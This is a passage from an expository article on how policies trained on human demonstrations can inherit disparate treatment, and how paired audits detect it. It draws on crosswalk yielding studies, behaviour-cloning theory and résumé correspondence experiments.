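# Auditing policies learned from human demonstrations for inherited disparate treatment

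## Learned policies, unequal treatment and paired tests

Many automated systems learn to act by copying recorded human decisions. A driving system may learn from logs of human driving, and a hiring tool from recruiters' past choices. If the people in the recordings treated one group worse than another, the system may learn to do the same. Economists and sociologists have an established test for such treatment in people. They present decision-makers with cases that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name or a face, and compare the responses. An auditor can run the same test on a learned system, but must find out both whether the system treats otherwise identical cases differently and whether it learned to do so from the people it copied. Hardly any published work answers both questions. The evidence on people comes from field experiments, most audits of machines have looked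 at single answers from language models, and much of the argument about systems that take many decisions in a row still rests on theoretical derivation.

### A crosswalk in Portland

Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, tested drivers in downtown Portland, Oregon. Three Black and three white men took turns waiting at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights, while observers counted the cars that drove past and timed how long each man waited for a driver to yield. Over 88 crossings and 173 drivers, twice as many cars passed the Black testers as the white testers, and the Black testers waited 32% longer.

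An earlier project report with the same title, by Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), describes the experiment in more detail and counts 168 drivers. All six men were in their twenties, of similar height and build, and wore the same grey shirt and khaki trousers. On a cue, each stepped up to the kerb as a fresh group of cars approached, turned slightly towards the traffic and stayed on the kerb until a driver clearly yielded. Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crosswalk, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than compliance. On average, 2.02 cars passed a Black tester, who waited 9.79 seconds, and 0.98 passed a White tester, who waited 7.40 seconds.

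Most of this gap came from drivers after the first. The first car stopped for 55.6% of White testers and 48.8% of Black testers, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.53). The reported percentages imply that when the first car didn't stop, the second stopped about half the time for White testers and perhaps one time in eight for Black testers. This evidence is thin, with only about twenty such crossings in each group, but Goddard and colleagues plausibly suggest that drivers may copy the car ahead. An observer who recorded only the first driver's decision at each crossing would have missed most of the difference.

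Later experiments had less consistent results. Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers’ Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, used a different Portland crossing, added women, randomised the order of the testers, and ran the test before and after the city marked a crosswalk there. A driver yielded in 60 of 319 trials before the marking and in 396 of 409 after it. After the marking, the first car stopped for 59% of White and 49% of Black pedestrians, but waiting times and the number of passing cars, the measures on which the first study had found a gap, showed no overall difference by race. In Las Vegas, Coughenour, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes*, found that at a crosswalk in a high-income area more cars drove through while a Black woman was in the roadway than while a White woman was. Drivers in some places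 seem to treat pedestrians differently by race, but the size of the effect and the measure that reveals it vary, so the first study's 32% figure should not be assumed to hold in other cities.

### Learning to drive from such drivers

Suppose an engineer records drivers like these and trains a car to do what they did. What would the car learn?

The engineer trains a *policy*, a learned rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes, or to probabilities over actions. The car observes camera images and its own speed, and its actions are braking, accelerating and steering. A *demonstration* is a recorded human decision, or sequence of decisions, used as a training example. Here it might be ten seconds of video together with a record of what the driver, called the *demonstrator*, did with the pedals.

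*Behaviour cloning* means training the policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lays out the steps: collect the demonstrations, choose a form for the model, choose a loss that measures the discrepancy between predicted and demonstrated actions, and train. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) puts the goal in one line, which in slightly different symbols is

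$$\arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)].$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $s$ is a recorded situation, $a$ is the action the demonstrator took in it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, on average.

The formula has no term for whether an action was good or fair. Behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025), so it treats whatever the demonstrator did as correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, likewise notes that the model copies the expert's path without learning why that path was good. If the drivers' readiness to brake depended on the pedestrian's race, and race is visible to the camera, then a policy that predicts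 their braking well will tend to brake differently by race too. Whether a particular policy does so depends on the data, the model and what else in the image predicts braking. This is an inference from the training objective; nobody has trained a car on the Portland drivers. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does, however, cite the crosswalk result as a reason to audit models that make driving decisions.

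An *episode* is one run of a policy from a starting situation to an outcome. For the car, an episode might begin when a pedestrian at the kerb comes into view and end when she has crossed or the car has passed her. In between, the policy might make dozens of small adjustments to the pedals and steering wheel.

Much automated driving starts from imitation. *TerraTransfer* (2026) describes a standard recipe that begins by imitating hundreds of thousands of hours of logged human driving, followed by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score). *DriveZero* (2026) instead presents a system that learns from another policy, which learned by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic. That system outscores the human driver on one benchmark without any human trajectories to copy. The concern about inherited disparate treatment therefore applies to many driving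 systems but not all, and it could apply to fewer if such methods spread.

Hiring is a simpler case. The policy reads a job advertisement and an application and outputs "invite" or "reject". A demonstration is one past application and the recruiter's recorded decision on it. An episode may be that single decision, or it may continue through follow-up questions and an interview to an offer.

If the hiring policy is a language model, the same procedure is usually called supervised fine-tuning, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) says "performs behavior cloning on expert demonstrations". *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token, a word or piece of a word, as the action. A model learns from recruiters' written assessments in the same way that the car learns from its drivers. In a well-known early case, *Training language models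 to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on answers that hired labelers had written. They then trained the model further by reinforcement learning on people's rankings of its outputs. After this second stage, an auditor who finds unequal treatment in the finished model can't assume it came from the demonstrations.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

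*Disparate treatment* means treating otherwise identical cases differently because of group membership or a signal of it. *Disparate impact* is the effect of a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more harshly on one group. Suppose a self-driving car is slow to yield to anybody on wide, fast roads, and the people who have to cross such roads are disproportionately Black. Black pedestrians will then wait longer on average, but this is disparate impact without disparate treatment, because the car would behave the same way towards a pedestrian of another race at the same kerb. A hiring policy that rejects every applicant with a year's gap in employment could similarly have a disparate impact on women who have taken time out to raise children.

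A paired test cannot detect either of these, because both pedestrians in the pair stand beside the same road and both applicants have the same gap. A policy can therefore pass a paired audit and still do one group a great deal of harm.

The terms disparate treatment and disparate impact come from American employment law, where disparate treatment usually implies a discriminatory motive. The standard definitions are in a footnote to *Teamsters v. United States*, a 1977 U.S. Supreme Court case about a trucking company that kept Black and Hispanic workers out of long-distance driving jobs. In a disparate treatment claim, "proof of discriminatory motive is critical", although a court can sometimes infer the motive from the mere fact of different treatment. A disparate impact claim requires no proof of motive, and the employer can defend against it by showing business necessity.

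Federal policy has recently moved against disparate-impact theory. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, violate the Constitution. By October the agency was close to withdrawing them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains.

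Motive is hard to establish even in people. Goddard and colleagues thought unconscious bias was the more likely explanation for what they saw, but they had not questioned the drivers and drew no firm conclusion about the source. A neural network may have nothing that corresponds to a motive. For a policy, "disparate treatment" therefore refers only to behaviour. It means that the decision or its probability changes when the auditor changes the group signal and holds everything else fixed. A lawyer might use such a result as evidence, but it does not establish liability.

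### Testers and letters

The audit of a policy derives from two kinds of experiment on people. In an in-person audit, researchers train pairs of testers matched on everything except the characteristic under test. Both testers visit the same landlord, lender or employer, present equivalent finances or qualifications, make the same request, and separately record what happened. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send written applications from invented people, suggest each applicant's group with a name or photograph, and count the replies. Résumé experiments on employers are a familiar example.

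In-person testing can follow an encounter to its end, including what happens after a friendly first answer. But two testers are never identical, and critics have objected that employers may be reacting to some other difference between them. Correspondence experiments let researchers control every word and collect large samples cheaply, but they usually stop at the reply, and a name may suggest social class as well as race.

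The Portland experiment was a looser kind of in-person test, since it compared drivers who happened to meet a Black tester with drivers who happened to meet a White one. It relied on the testers alternating turns to keep the two groups of drivers similar. An auditor can test a policy more strictly by having the same policy meet both pedestrians at the same kerb, in the same light and at the same speed. A correspondence experiment needs almost no changes to work on a hiring model. Testing a driving policy in a simulator is more like an in-person audit, because the pedestrian stays in view throughout the encounter.

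### Why ordinary records cannot replace the test

Comparing average outcomes by group in the policy's own logs can show a gap where there is no disparate treatment, though it takes less work than paired testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy yields on 80% of approaches on a slow street and 20% on a fast one, whoever is waiting. If 70% of the Black pedestrians in the log cross the fast street, and only 30% of the White pedestrians do, the average yield rates are 38% for Black pedestrians and 62% for White pedestrians. The 24-point gap comes entirely from which street they cross.

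Averages can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the policy yields to Black pedestrians ten percentage points less often than to White pedestrians on both streets, so 70% of the time on the slow street and 10% on the other. If 70% of the Black pedestrians now cross the slow street, while the White pedestrians split evenly, the log shows the policy yielding to Black pedestrians 52% of the time and to White pedestrians 50%, even though it treats Black pedestrians worse on both streets.

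Comparing pedestrians on the same street would fix this example because the log records the street, but it would not account for factors that nobody recorded. The pedestrian deaths that prompted the Portland study show this problem. Goddard and colleagues cite federal figures for 2000 to 2010 in which 3.93 Black men per 100,000 died as pedestrians, compared with 1.78 White men. A racial gap remained after adjustment for urban traffic exposure, socioeconomic status and alcohol. Driver behaviour, street lighting or vehicle speeds might explain some of the remaining gap. These causes cannot be separated using the figures alone, but an experiment that varies the pedestrian's race on the same street can isolate the part due to drivers.

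Records are sometimes enough, when a disparity is so large that it has few innocent explanations. In the *Teamsters* case, 5% of the company's employees were Black, but only 8 of its 1,828 long-distance drivers were, and the government added testimony about more than 40 specific incidents. The Supreme Court accepted statistics as competent proof but warned that they can be rebutted, for instance when population figures misdescribe the pool of qualified applicants. A difference of seven or ten percentage points in how often a car stops has many more possible innocent explanations than the disparity in *Teamsters*.

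Learned policies make the problem worse because a policy can respond to anything in the image or text, while an analyst can adjust only for the few recorded variables. The car may be braking for a pushchair, an umbrella or a way of standing that the log doesn't record. Average yield rates in the training logs cannot show on their own that the human drivers treated pedestrians unequally, because those drivers also met different people on different streets.

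## How unequal treatment passes from demonstrators to a policy

A cloned policy reaches its lowest training loss when its action probabilities match the demonstrators'. Suppose that in a certain scene drivers yield to a Black pedestrian 45% of the time. If the policy gives yielding a probability $q$ there, its average loss on those drivers' decisions is

$$L(q) = -0.45\log q \;-\; 0.55\log(1-q),$$

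which is smallest at $q = 0.45$. Every other value costs something, including the 60% at which the same drivers yield to a White pedestrian.

The same holds across all scenes at once. As Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, show, minimising the cloning loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the human's policy and the learned one. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they agree. Write $g$ for the *group signal*, the feature that suggests a person's group, and $x$ for everything else in the scene. The loss is then, up to a constant,

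$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,g)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_h(\cdot \mid x,g)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x,g)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_h$ is the demonstrators' policy. A model flexible enough to handle each combination of $x$ and $g$ separately does best by matching the demonstrators in every combination that the data cover. It therefore also learns any difference in how they treated two people in the same scene.

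How many demonstrations this takes depends on how many policies the learner has to choose between. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a guarantee for $n$ demonstrated episodes and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_{H^2}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi_h}\big) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

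The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of disagreement, between the learned policy's episodes and the demonstrators' episodes. It shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows if the candidates include the demonstrators' own policy. Foster and colleagues allow the demonstrator to be any policy, so the theorem covers prejudiced drivers as well as fair ones.

Recording more demonstrations from the same drivers makes the policy copy them more exactly, including their prejudice. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied demonstrators who follow a good policy most of the time and a corrupting one the rest of the time. Plain cloning converges on the mixture. If slips happen about once per episode or more, recovering the good policy takes a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the episode, even for a learner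 that knows the rate and form of the corruption. They had typos and reasoning mistakes in mind, but the same mixture could describe drivers who sometimes make decisions based on race.

A real network's limited capacity and data can weaken inheritance. If the policy cannot distinguish the two pedestrians, it learns one pooled rate for both, which removes the gap. With nine White pedestrians for every Black one, that rate is 58.5%.

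### From probabilities to actions

*Decoding* turns the policy's probabilities into an action, and the choice of decoding rule can widen the demonstrators' gap or remove it. If the policy samples its actions, the car yields with the probability the policy has learned. If the policy always takes the most likely action, the car yields whenever that probability is above one half. Sampling at a lower *temperature* is a compromise between these rules. It raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, with $\tau$ below 1, and rescales the results to sum to one.

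Suppose demonstrators yield to 60% of White pedestrians and 45% of Black pedestrians in one scene, and to 90% and 75% in another. A perfect clone then yields as follows.

| Decoding rule | First scene: White / Black | Gap | Second scene: White / Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60% / 45% | 15 points | 90% / 75% | 15 points |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% / 40% | 29 points | 99% / 90% | 9 points |
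| Likeliest action | 100% / 0% | 100 points | 100% / 100% | none |

All of these cars have learned the same thing. In the first scene, the demonstrators' rates fall on either side of one half, so always taking the most likely action turns a moderate difference into an all-or-nothing one. In the second scene, both rates are above one half, so the gap disappears from the car's behaviour but remains in the probabilities it learned. If rain lowered both rates by 30 percentage points and the policy had learned this too, the car that had stopped for everybody would stop for every White pedestrian and no Black one. An auditor therefore has to test the decoding rule that the deployed system uses, and should also read the underlying probabilities if the developer allows it.

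Some policies output a quantity, such as brake pedal pressure, instead of choosing between two options. If such a policy outputs the average pressure that drivers applied, it preserves the difference in average pressure between groups. The car may also brake only partially for everyone, although no driver braked that way.

### Pooling demonstrators who differ

The 60% and 45% are averages over many drivers, who can differ widely, and cloning weights each driver by the number of decisions they contributed. If two thirds of the drivers yield 60% of the time to anybody, and the remaining third yield to 60% of White but only 15% of Black pedestrians, the pooled rates are 60% and 45%. A car that always takes the most likely action would then never yield to Black pedestrians, although most of the drivers it learned from did not discriminate.

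Pooling can also help. *Transcendence* (2024) shows that low-temperature sampling works like a majority vote among the demonstrators, so a model can outperform each of the people it learned from. If the drivers are more courteous, with two thirds yielding to 90% of everybody and a third yielding to only 45% of Black pedestrians, the pooled rates are 75% for Black pedestrians and 90% for others. Both rates are above half, so the majority vote is to yield to both groups. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated. Drivers meet this condition when they fail to yield for unrelated reasons, such as being tired or adjusting the radio, but voting can't remove a prejudice that most of them share.

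Pooling demonstrations can create a gap in treatment that no individual demonstrator had. For example, a strict recruiter might invite 20% of applicants and a lenient one 60%, each without regard to sex. If the strict recruiter handles three quarters of the women's applications and one quarter of the men's, 30% of women and 50% of men in the pooled records are invited. A policy trained without information about which recruiter made each decision will learn that difference from the applicant's sex. When the auditor replaces a man's name with a woman's, the policy's decision changes, though neither recruiter's would have.

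### Predicting the decision or predicting the outcome

Cloning predicts what a human decided, but many systems predict how a decision turned out, such as whether a new employee did well. Prejudice in the records can have the opposite effect on these systems. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) explains the difference using a model of police searches.

Each person in their model has recorded characteristics $X$, such as age and location, and a race $R$, which is 1 for African Americans and 0 for whites. There are also characteristics $U$ that the officer notices but nobody writes down, such as a nervous manner. $Y$ is 1 if the person is carrying contraband. The officer searches when

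$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X,U,R] \;\ge\; c - \tau R.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a search and $\tau$ is the officer's prejudice, an extra payoff from searching an African American. An officer with a larger $\tau$ will search African Americans on weaker suspicion.

The data scientist learns $Y$ only for people whom officers searched. Among African Americans with the same record $x$, an algorithm trained on those searches predicts

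$$\mu(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[U^* \mid U^* \ge c - \tau - \mu(x)\big],$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the true rate of carrying contraband among all of them and $U^*$ is the amount by which the officer's unrecorded impression raises or lowers one person's probability. Officers pick the people who look riskiest to them, so the second term is positive and the algorithm overestimates risk in the general population. As prejudice grows, officers search more African Americans who do not look risky, and their average $U^*$ falls. The predicted risk for African Americans falls with it, while the prediction for whites stays where it was. In the extreme case officers search every African American, and the overestimate disappears. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*.

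If the algorithm predicts searches across everyone, the result is the opposite. More prejudice leads police to search more African Americans with any given record, which raises their predicted probability of search. More prejudice also raises the predictions for African Americans when the data scientist counts everyone the police did not search as carrying nothing.

In hiring, prejudice reduces the number of cases from the disadvantaged group instead of increasing it, but the argument still works. Take applicants with identical résumés, half of whom interview well and have an 80% chance of succeeding in the job, while the other half interview badly and have a 40% chance. A manager hires White applicants whose chance is at least 30%, which is all of them, but demands at least 50% from Black applicants and so hires only those who interviewed well. Nobody records how the interviews went. From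 the résumé and race alone, three algorithms would learn these scores:

| What the algorithm predicts | Whose records it uses | White score | Black score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the job | People the manager hired | 60% | 80% | Reversal |
| The manager's decision | All applicants | 100% | 50% | Inheritance |
| Hired and succeeded | All applicants | 60% | 40% | Inheritance |

An unprejudiced manager would have produced equal scores in every row. The 80% figure overestimates the true rate for Black applicants in general, which is 60%, but this error favours them.

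Rambachan and Roth illustrated this with New York City's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which contain more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the unrecorded $U$ and selectively discarded searches to create training sets with different amounts of bias. As they raised the bias, the algorithm predicting contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the algorithms predicting searches, or searches that found something, placed more there. Because the bias was synthetic, the exercise checks the model's logic on realistic data and doesn't show what any police force's algorithm does.

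Reversal also depends on the strong assumptions that the human saw relevant information missing from the data and that prejudice did not affect how outcomes were measured. The second assumption fails if a manager gives Black employees worse reviews for the same work. The theorem describes how scores change as prejudice grows, but it does not show that the resulting decisions are fair at any level of prejudice.

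One also cannot count on employers to prefer the outcome-based score. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares the profits a firm would make from disadvantaged applicants using a score that predicts qualification and one that predicts past decisions. In Jin's model, the two are equally profitable at one level of past prejudice. Below that level, predicting qualification is more profitable. Above it, predicting past decisions is more profitable, so a firm choosing by profit would use the score that passes on prejudice where that prejudice had been worst. A plausible reason is that a very prejudiced manager accepts only exceptional people, so an algorithm that learns to predict qualification from them badly overestimates everyone else.

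### When inconsistent humans make better teachers

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) asked what happens if the biased humans are also inconsistent. In his model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate to interview. Type 1 candidates pass the interview with probability $p_1$, which is higher than the probability $p_0$ for Type 0, but the recruiter prefers Type 0. Random influences such as mood or the weather sometimes override this preference, so the recruiter picks Type 1 a fraction $q$ of the time, where $q$ is at most one half.

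The firm's records show only whether a candidate was both interviewed and successful. An algorithm trained on them gives Type 1 a score of $q\,p_1$ and Type 0 a score of $(1-q)\,p_0$, where $q$ is the share of cases in which the recruiter picks Type 1, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the two types' pass rates. It then always selects the type with the higher score. Suppose Type 1 candidates pass 60% of the time and Type 0 candidates 30%. If the recruiter picks Type 1 in 40% of cases, the scores are 0.24 and 0.18, and the algorithm selects Type 1 every time. If the recruiter picks Type 1 in only 25% of cases, the scores are 0.15 and 0.225, and the algorithm never selects Type 1, which is worse than what the recruiter did. With these pass rates, the algorithm selects Type 1 only if the recruiter picked Type 1 in more than a third of cases.

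Even above the threshold, the scores understate Type 1's advantage unless the recruiter chose completely at random. This is consistent with Rambachan and Roth, whose "hired and succeeded" score also falls as prejudice rises. Cowgill argues that a score lowered in this way can still be the higher of the two.

A clone cannot make this correction because it learns only to reproduce the recruiter's choices, and the recruiter chose Type 0 at least half the time, however well the occasional Type 1 candidate did. A clone that samples its actions would repeat the recruiter's proportions, and one that takes the most likely action would select Type 0 every time, barring an exact tie. Randomness in the demonstrations helps only if the learner also has data on the outcomes of those choices. In Cowgill's model, differences between recruiters also count as useful randomness if the firm assigns applications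 to them at random.

Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. An algorithm trained to predict who would pass the interviews overrode human screeners in randomly chosen cases. Candidates picked only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass a double-blind interview and get an offer than candidates picked by both the algorithm and the screeners. The algorithm also increased hiring of women, racial minorities and graduates of non-elite colleges. This is good evidence that a model trained on flawed human records can do better than the humans, but it doesn't show that the model treats groups equally. Cowgill notes that an algorithm can penalize a group and still select more of its members than people did, if the people penalized them more. A paired test could therefore find disparate treatment in a policy that treats the group better than the demonstrators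 did.

### Learning a reward instead

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that explains the demonstrators' choices, then trains a policy to maximise it. Whether the policy inherits their prejudice depends on what the reward can express. The officer in Rambachan and Roth's model acts on a payoff of $Y + \tau R - c$. A learner whose reward may depend on race would explain his searches best by including the $\tau R$ term, as if searching African Americans were one of the aims of policing. If the designer allows only contraband ($Y$) and cost ($c$) into the reward, it cannot include that term. If the designer also allows neighbourhood, the weight on neighbourhood may reflect some of the prejudice. These conclusions follow from the model and are not backed by experiments.

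In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designer supplies the reward, whether a policy inherits unequal treatment depends on where the reward comes from. A reward based on measured outcomes can behave like the first row of the hiring table, with the same weakness if outcomes exist only for people whom a human selected. A policy that can try out decisions itself reduces that problem because it gets results for some people whom the humans would have turned away. A reward based on human approval is learned from human judgments, such as the rankings that Ouyang and colleagues used to train GPT-3 further. If those judgments are biased, a model that learns to predict them inherits the bias for the same reason that a clone does.

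### Deleting the group label

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue that withholding the group label from a policy can fail to prevent unequal treatment. If some calculation $g(x)$ recovers the group $z$ from the other features $x$, then any rule $f(x,z)$ that uses the group can be rewritten as $f(x,g(x))$, which makes the same decisions without formally using the group.

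A policy can also treat groups unequally when its inputs only partly reveal who belongs to which group. Lipton and colleagues simulated a firm that had hired purely on work experience, and women had less experience on average. They then applied a method that equalises hiring rates but withholds sex from the finished model. The method came close to equal rates by favouring long hair, and it rejected several short-haired women with more than twelve years' experience whom the old process would have hired. In a second test, they used about 9,000 applications to a master's programme that had admitted men and women at almost equal rates. They changed a quarter of the admitted women to rejections and trained a model on the altered records without the gender field. The model admitted women at 71% of the men's rate. The altered records presumably caused much of that shortfall, although the remaining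 fields predicted gender only slightly better than chance.

A driving policy works from camera images, so it has no race field to delete. Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, warn that a robot learning to navigate from human demonstrations could pick up gender from the recorded paths alone, even where a person looking at the same paths could not. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, argue that robots that imitate human movement can reproduce discrimination. Neither paper measured this in a trained robot.

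The clearest measurement comes from text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 applications to a public policy master's programme, each with a human score from 4 to 20. They raised the men's scores by an average of $b$ points, lowered the women's by the same amount, and trained models to predict the altered scores from numerical representations of the text, leaving out the gender field. They then used language models to rewrite each application as a man's and as a woman's and compared the predictions. Two such versions are a *matched pair*, two cases identical except for the group signal, and the average difference between them is the *audited gap*. Isley and colleagues derive that for a well-fitted model

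$$\text{audited gap} = \text{gap}_0 + 2b\,\Delta.$$

The first term is the gap that a model trained on the original scores would show. $\Delta$ is how far the rewriting moves the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. The product $2b\,\Delta$ is the *inherited gap*. If the original scores are assumed to be unbiased, this is the part of the gap that would disappear if the scorers had treated the groups alike. A model that could not detect gender at all would have $\Delta = 0$ and so no inherited gap by this measure.

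In these applications $\Delta$ was 0.91, so the text revealed gender almost completely. At the largest bias the researchers tried, 2.5 points, the formula predicts an inherited gap of about 4.6 points on the 4-to-20 scale, and the share of women in the top fifth fell almost to zero. The gaps they measured broadly followed the formula. This is strong evidence of inheritance in a single decision, although the researchers added the bias themselves and in a very regular form.

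Removing names, pronouns and other explicit markers before training did not solve the problem. Shown one application from a man and one from a woman, a model could still tell which was which 81% of the time, so biased scores could still influence the predictions. An audit that swapped only the explicit markers would leave the remaining clues unchanged and find no difference. When the text was replaced with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as coursework and experience, models showed almost no audited gap, even when the scores they learned from were heavily biased.

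Rambachan and Roth show that when the remaining features reveal race only partly, extra prejudice in the records may change the average prediction for whites more than the one for African Americans. The effect depends on which additional African Americans a more prejudiced officer searches. If they have features that are more common among whites, most of the change in predictions will be for white people with those features.

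### What the demonstrator could see and the policy cannot

Cloning can go wrong when the demonstrator reacted to something missing from the recording. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of highway driving filmed by drones. The film shows each car's position and speed but not the tail lights of the car in front, which the human driver was watching. In their simplified version, the driver always makes the right choice and earns a reward of 1. The tail light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the film shows, so the driver's choices look random, and a clone that perfectly matches how often the driver makes each choice earns 0.5 on average.

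Cloning provably reproduces the demonstrator's performance when the learner observes everything that the demonstrator acted on. When the learner observes less, matching that performance depends on whether the observed features block every hidden influence that links the action to the reward. The usual forms of inverse reinforcement learning also assume that the learner and demonstrator observe the same things, so switching to them does not by itself fix the problem.

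Zhang and colleagues were not writing about discrimination, but a hidden cue would make a cloned policy discriminate if the cue were more common in one group than another. Suppose that drivers respond only to whether a pedestrian is leaning forward, yielding to 80% of people who lean and 20% of people who don't, and that the recording is too coarse to show posture. If 60% of White pedestrians and 40% of Black pedestrians lean forward, perhaps because some have learned not to expect cars to stop, the recorded yield rates are 56% and 44%. The clone uses race as a stand-in for posture. A paired test of the car would find a 12-point gap. This would be real disparate treatment, but the car would not have inherited it from the drivers, who treated people with the same posture identically.

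Isley and colleagues found a possible case of this. Their model trained on unaltered scores rated the male version of an application 0.64 points lower than the female version. Models given broader information showed almost no gap, which suggests that the admissions staff had not been biased and that gender was a proxy for something missing from the text representation. They suggest the same explanation for Amazon's internal hiring algorithm, which penalised résumés containing terms like "women's". That behaviour is usually attributed to prejudice in past hiring, but a model that lacked job-relevant information correlated with gender could have behaved the same way. The public facts fit both explanations.

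Demonstrators may also know more about a protected attribute than the policy can infer from its inputs. A recruiter who met the applicants knew their race, but a policy trained on the applicants' written answers may have little evidence of it. The policy will then copy the recruiter's prejudice weakly or not at all.

### Too few demonstrations

A group that rarely appears in the demonstrations can get worse treatment from the policy even if every demonstrator was fair. Parekh and colleagues derived a bound by splitting the cloning loss by type of situation. If a type makes up a share $\rho$ of the data and the policy diverges from the demonstrators by $L$ on average, it can diverge by as much as $L/\rho$ on that type.

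Suppose drivers yield to 60% of pedestrians in every group, the average divergence is 0.01, and one group makes up 5% of the recorded pedestrians. The bound keeps the policy's yield rate for the other 95% within about seven points of the drivers' 60%, but for the small group it allows anything from about 30% to about 85%. A training report that gave only the average would look excellent even if the small group's rate were at either end of that range.

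Parekh and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. With 21 demonstrations for each position, the robot's success rates were reasonably even. When they cut one position to 9 demonstrations and raised the others to 27, keeping the total at 63, success at the position with fewer demonstrations dropped significantly, whichever position it was. In a second task, cutting the demonstrations of one of two behaviours from 15 to 10 was enough to cause a similar drop. Neither task involved groups of people, and much of what a network learns about one pedestrian may apply to another, so the effect on a driving policy could be smaller.

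Poor perception produces a similar failure. Hurtado and colleagues cite research in which the vision systems of autonomous vehicles made more errors in recognising pedestrians with darker skin. A car that recognises someone late will brake late, however its demonstrators drove. A policy that lacks skill may behave erratically, stopping too early as well as too late, whereas one that has copied prejudice should err consistently in one direction. But a late stop harms the pedestrian in either case, and the two causes can be hard to tell apart with few test cases. More demonstrations involving the neglected group should shrink a gap caused by scarce data, while more demonstrations from prejudiced drivers would only teach the policy their prejudice more precisely.

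## Building matched cases and presenting them to the policy

An auditor can measure a gap, whatever its cause, only with cases that differ only in the group signal. Economists built such cases long before anyone tested learned policies, and two of their résumé experiments still serve as templates.

### Two résumé experiments

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with applications from invented people. They took résumés that real job seekers had posted online, removed the names and contact details, and sorted them into higher and lower quality before assigning a race to each. They used the Boston résumés in Chicago and the Chicago résumés in Boston, swapping in local schools and employers. This kept the applications realistic without copying anyone who was looking for work in the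 same city.

To choose names for their résumé experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth certificates for first names far more common in one racial group than in the other, and asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records but not to many of the people they asked. They answered most job ads with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one résumé in each pair to carry an African-American name.

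Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points and a ratio of 1.5. Employers treated the two groups equally for 88% of the ads, mostly because they called back no one. They favoured the White applicants for 111 of the remaining ads and the African-American applicants for 46.

Nearly twenty years later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed an experiment that could measure discrimination at individual companies. They applied for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers, aiming for 125 jobs per employer, each in a different county. They sent up to four pairs of applications for each job, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. Schools, work histories and other details varied at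 random.

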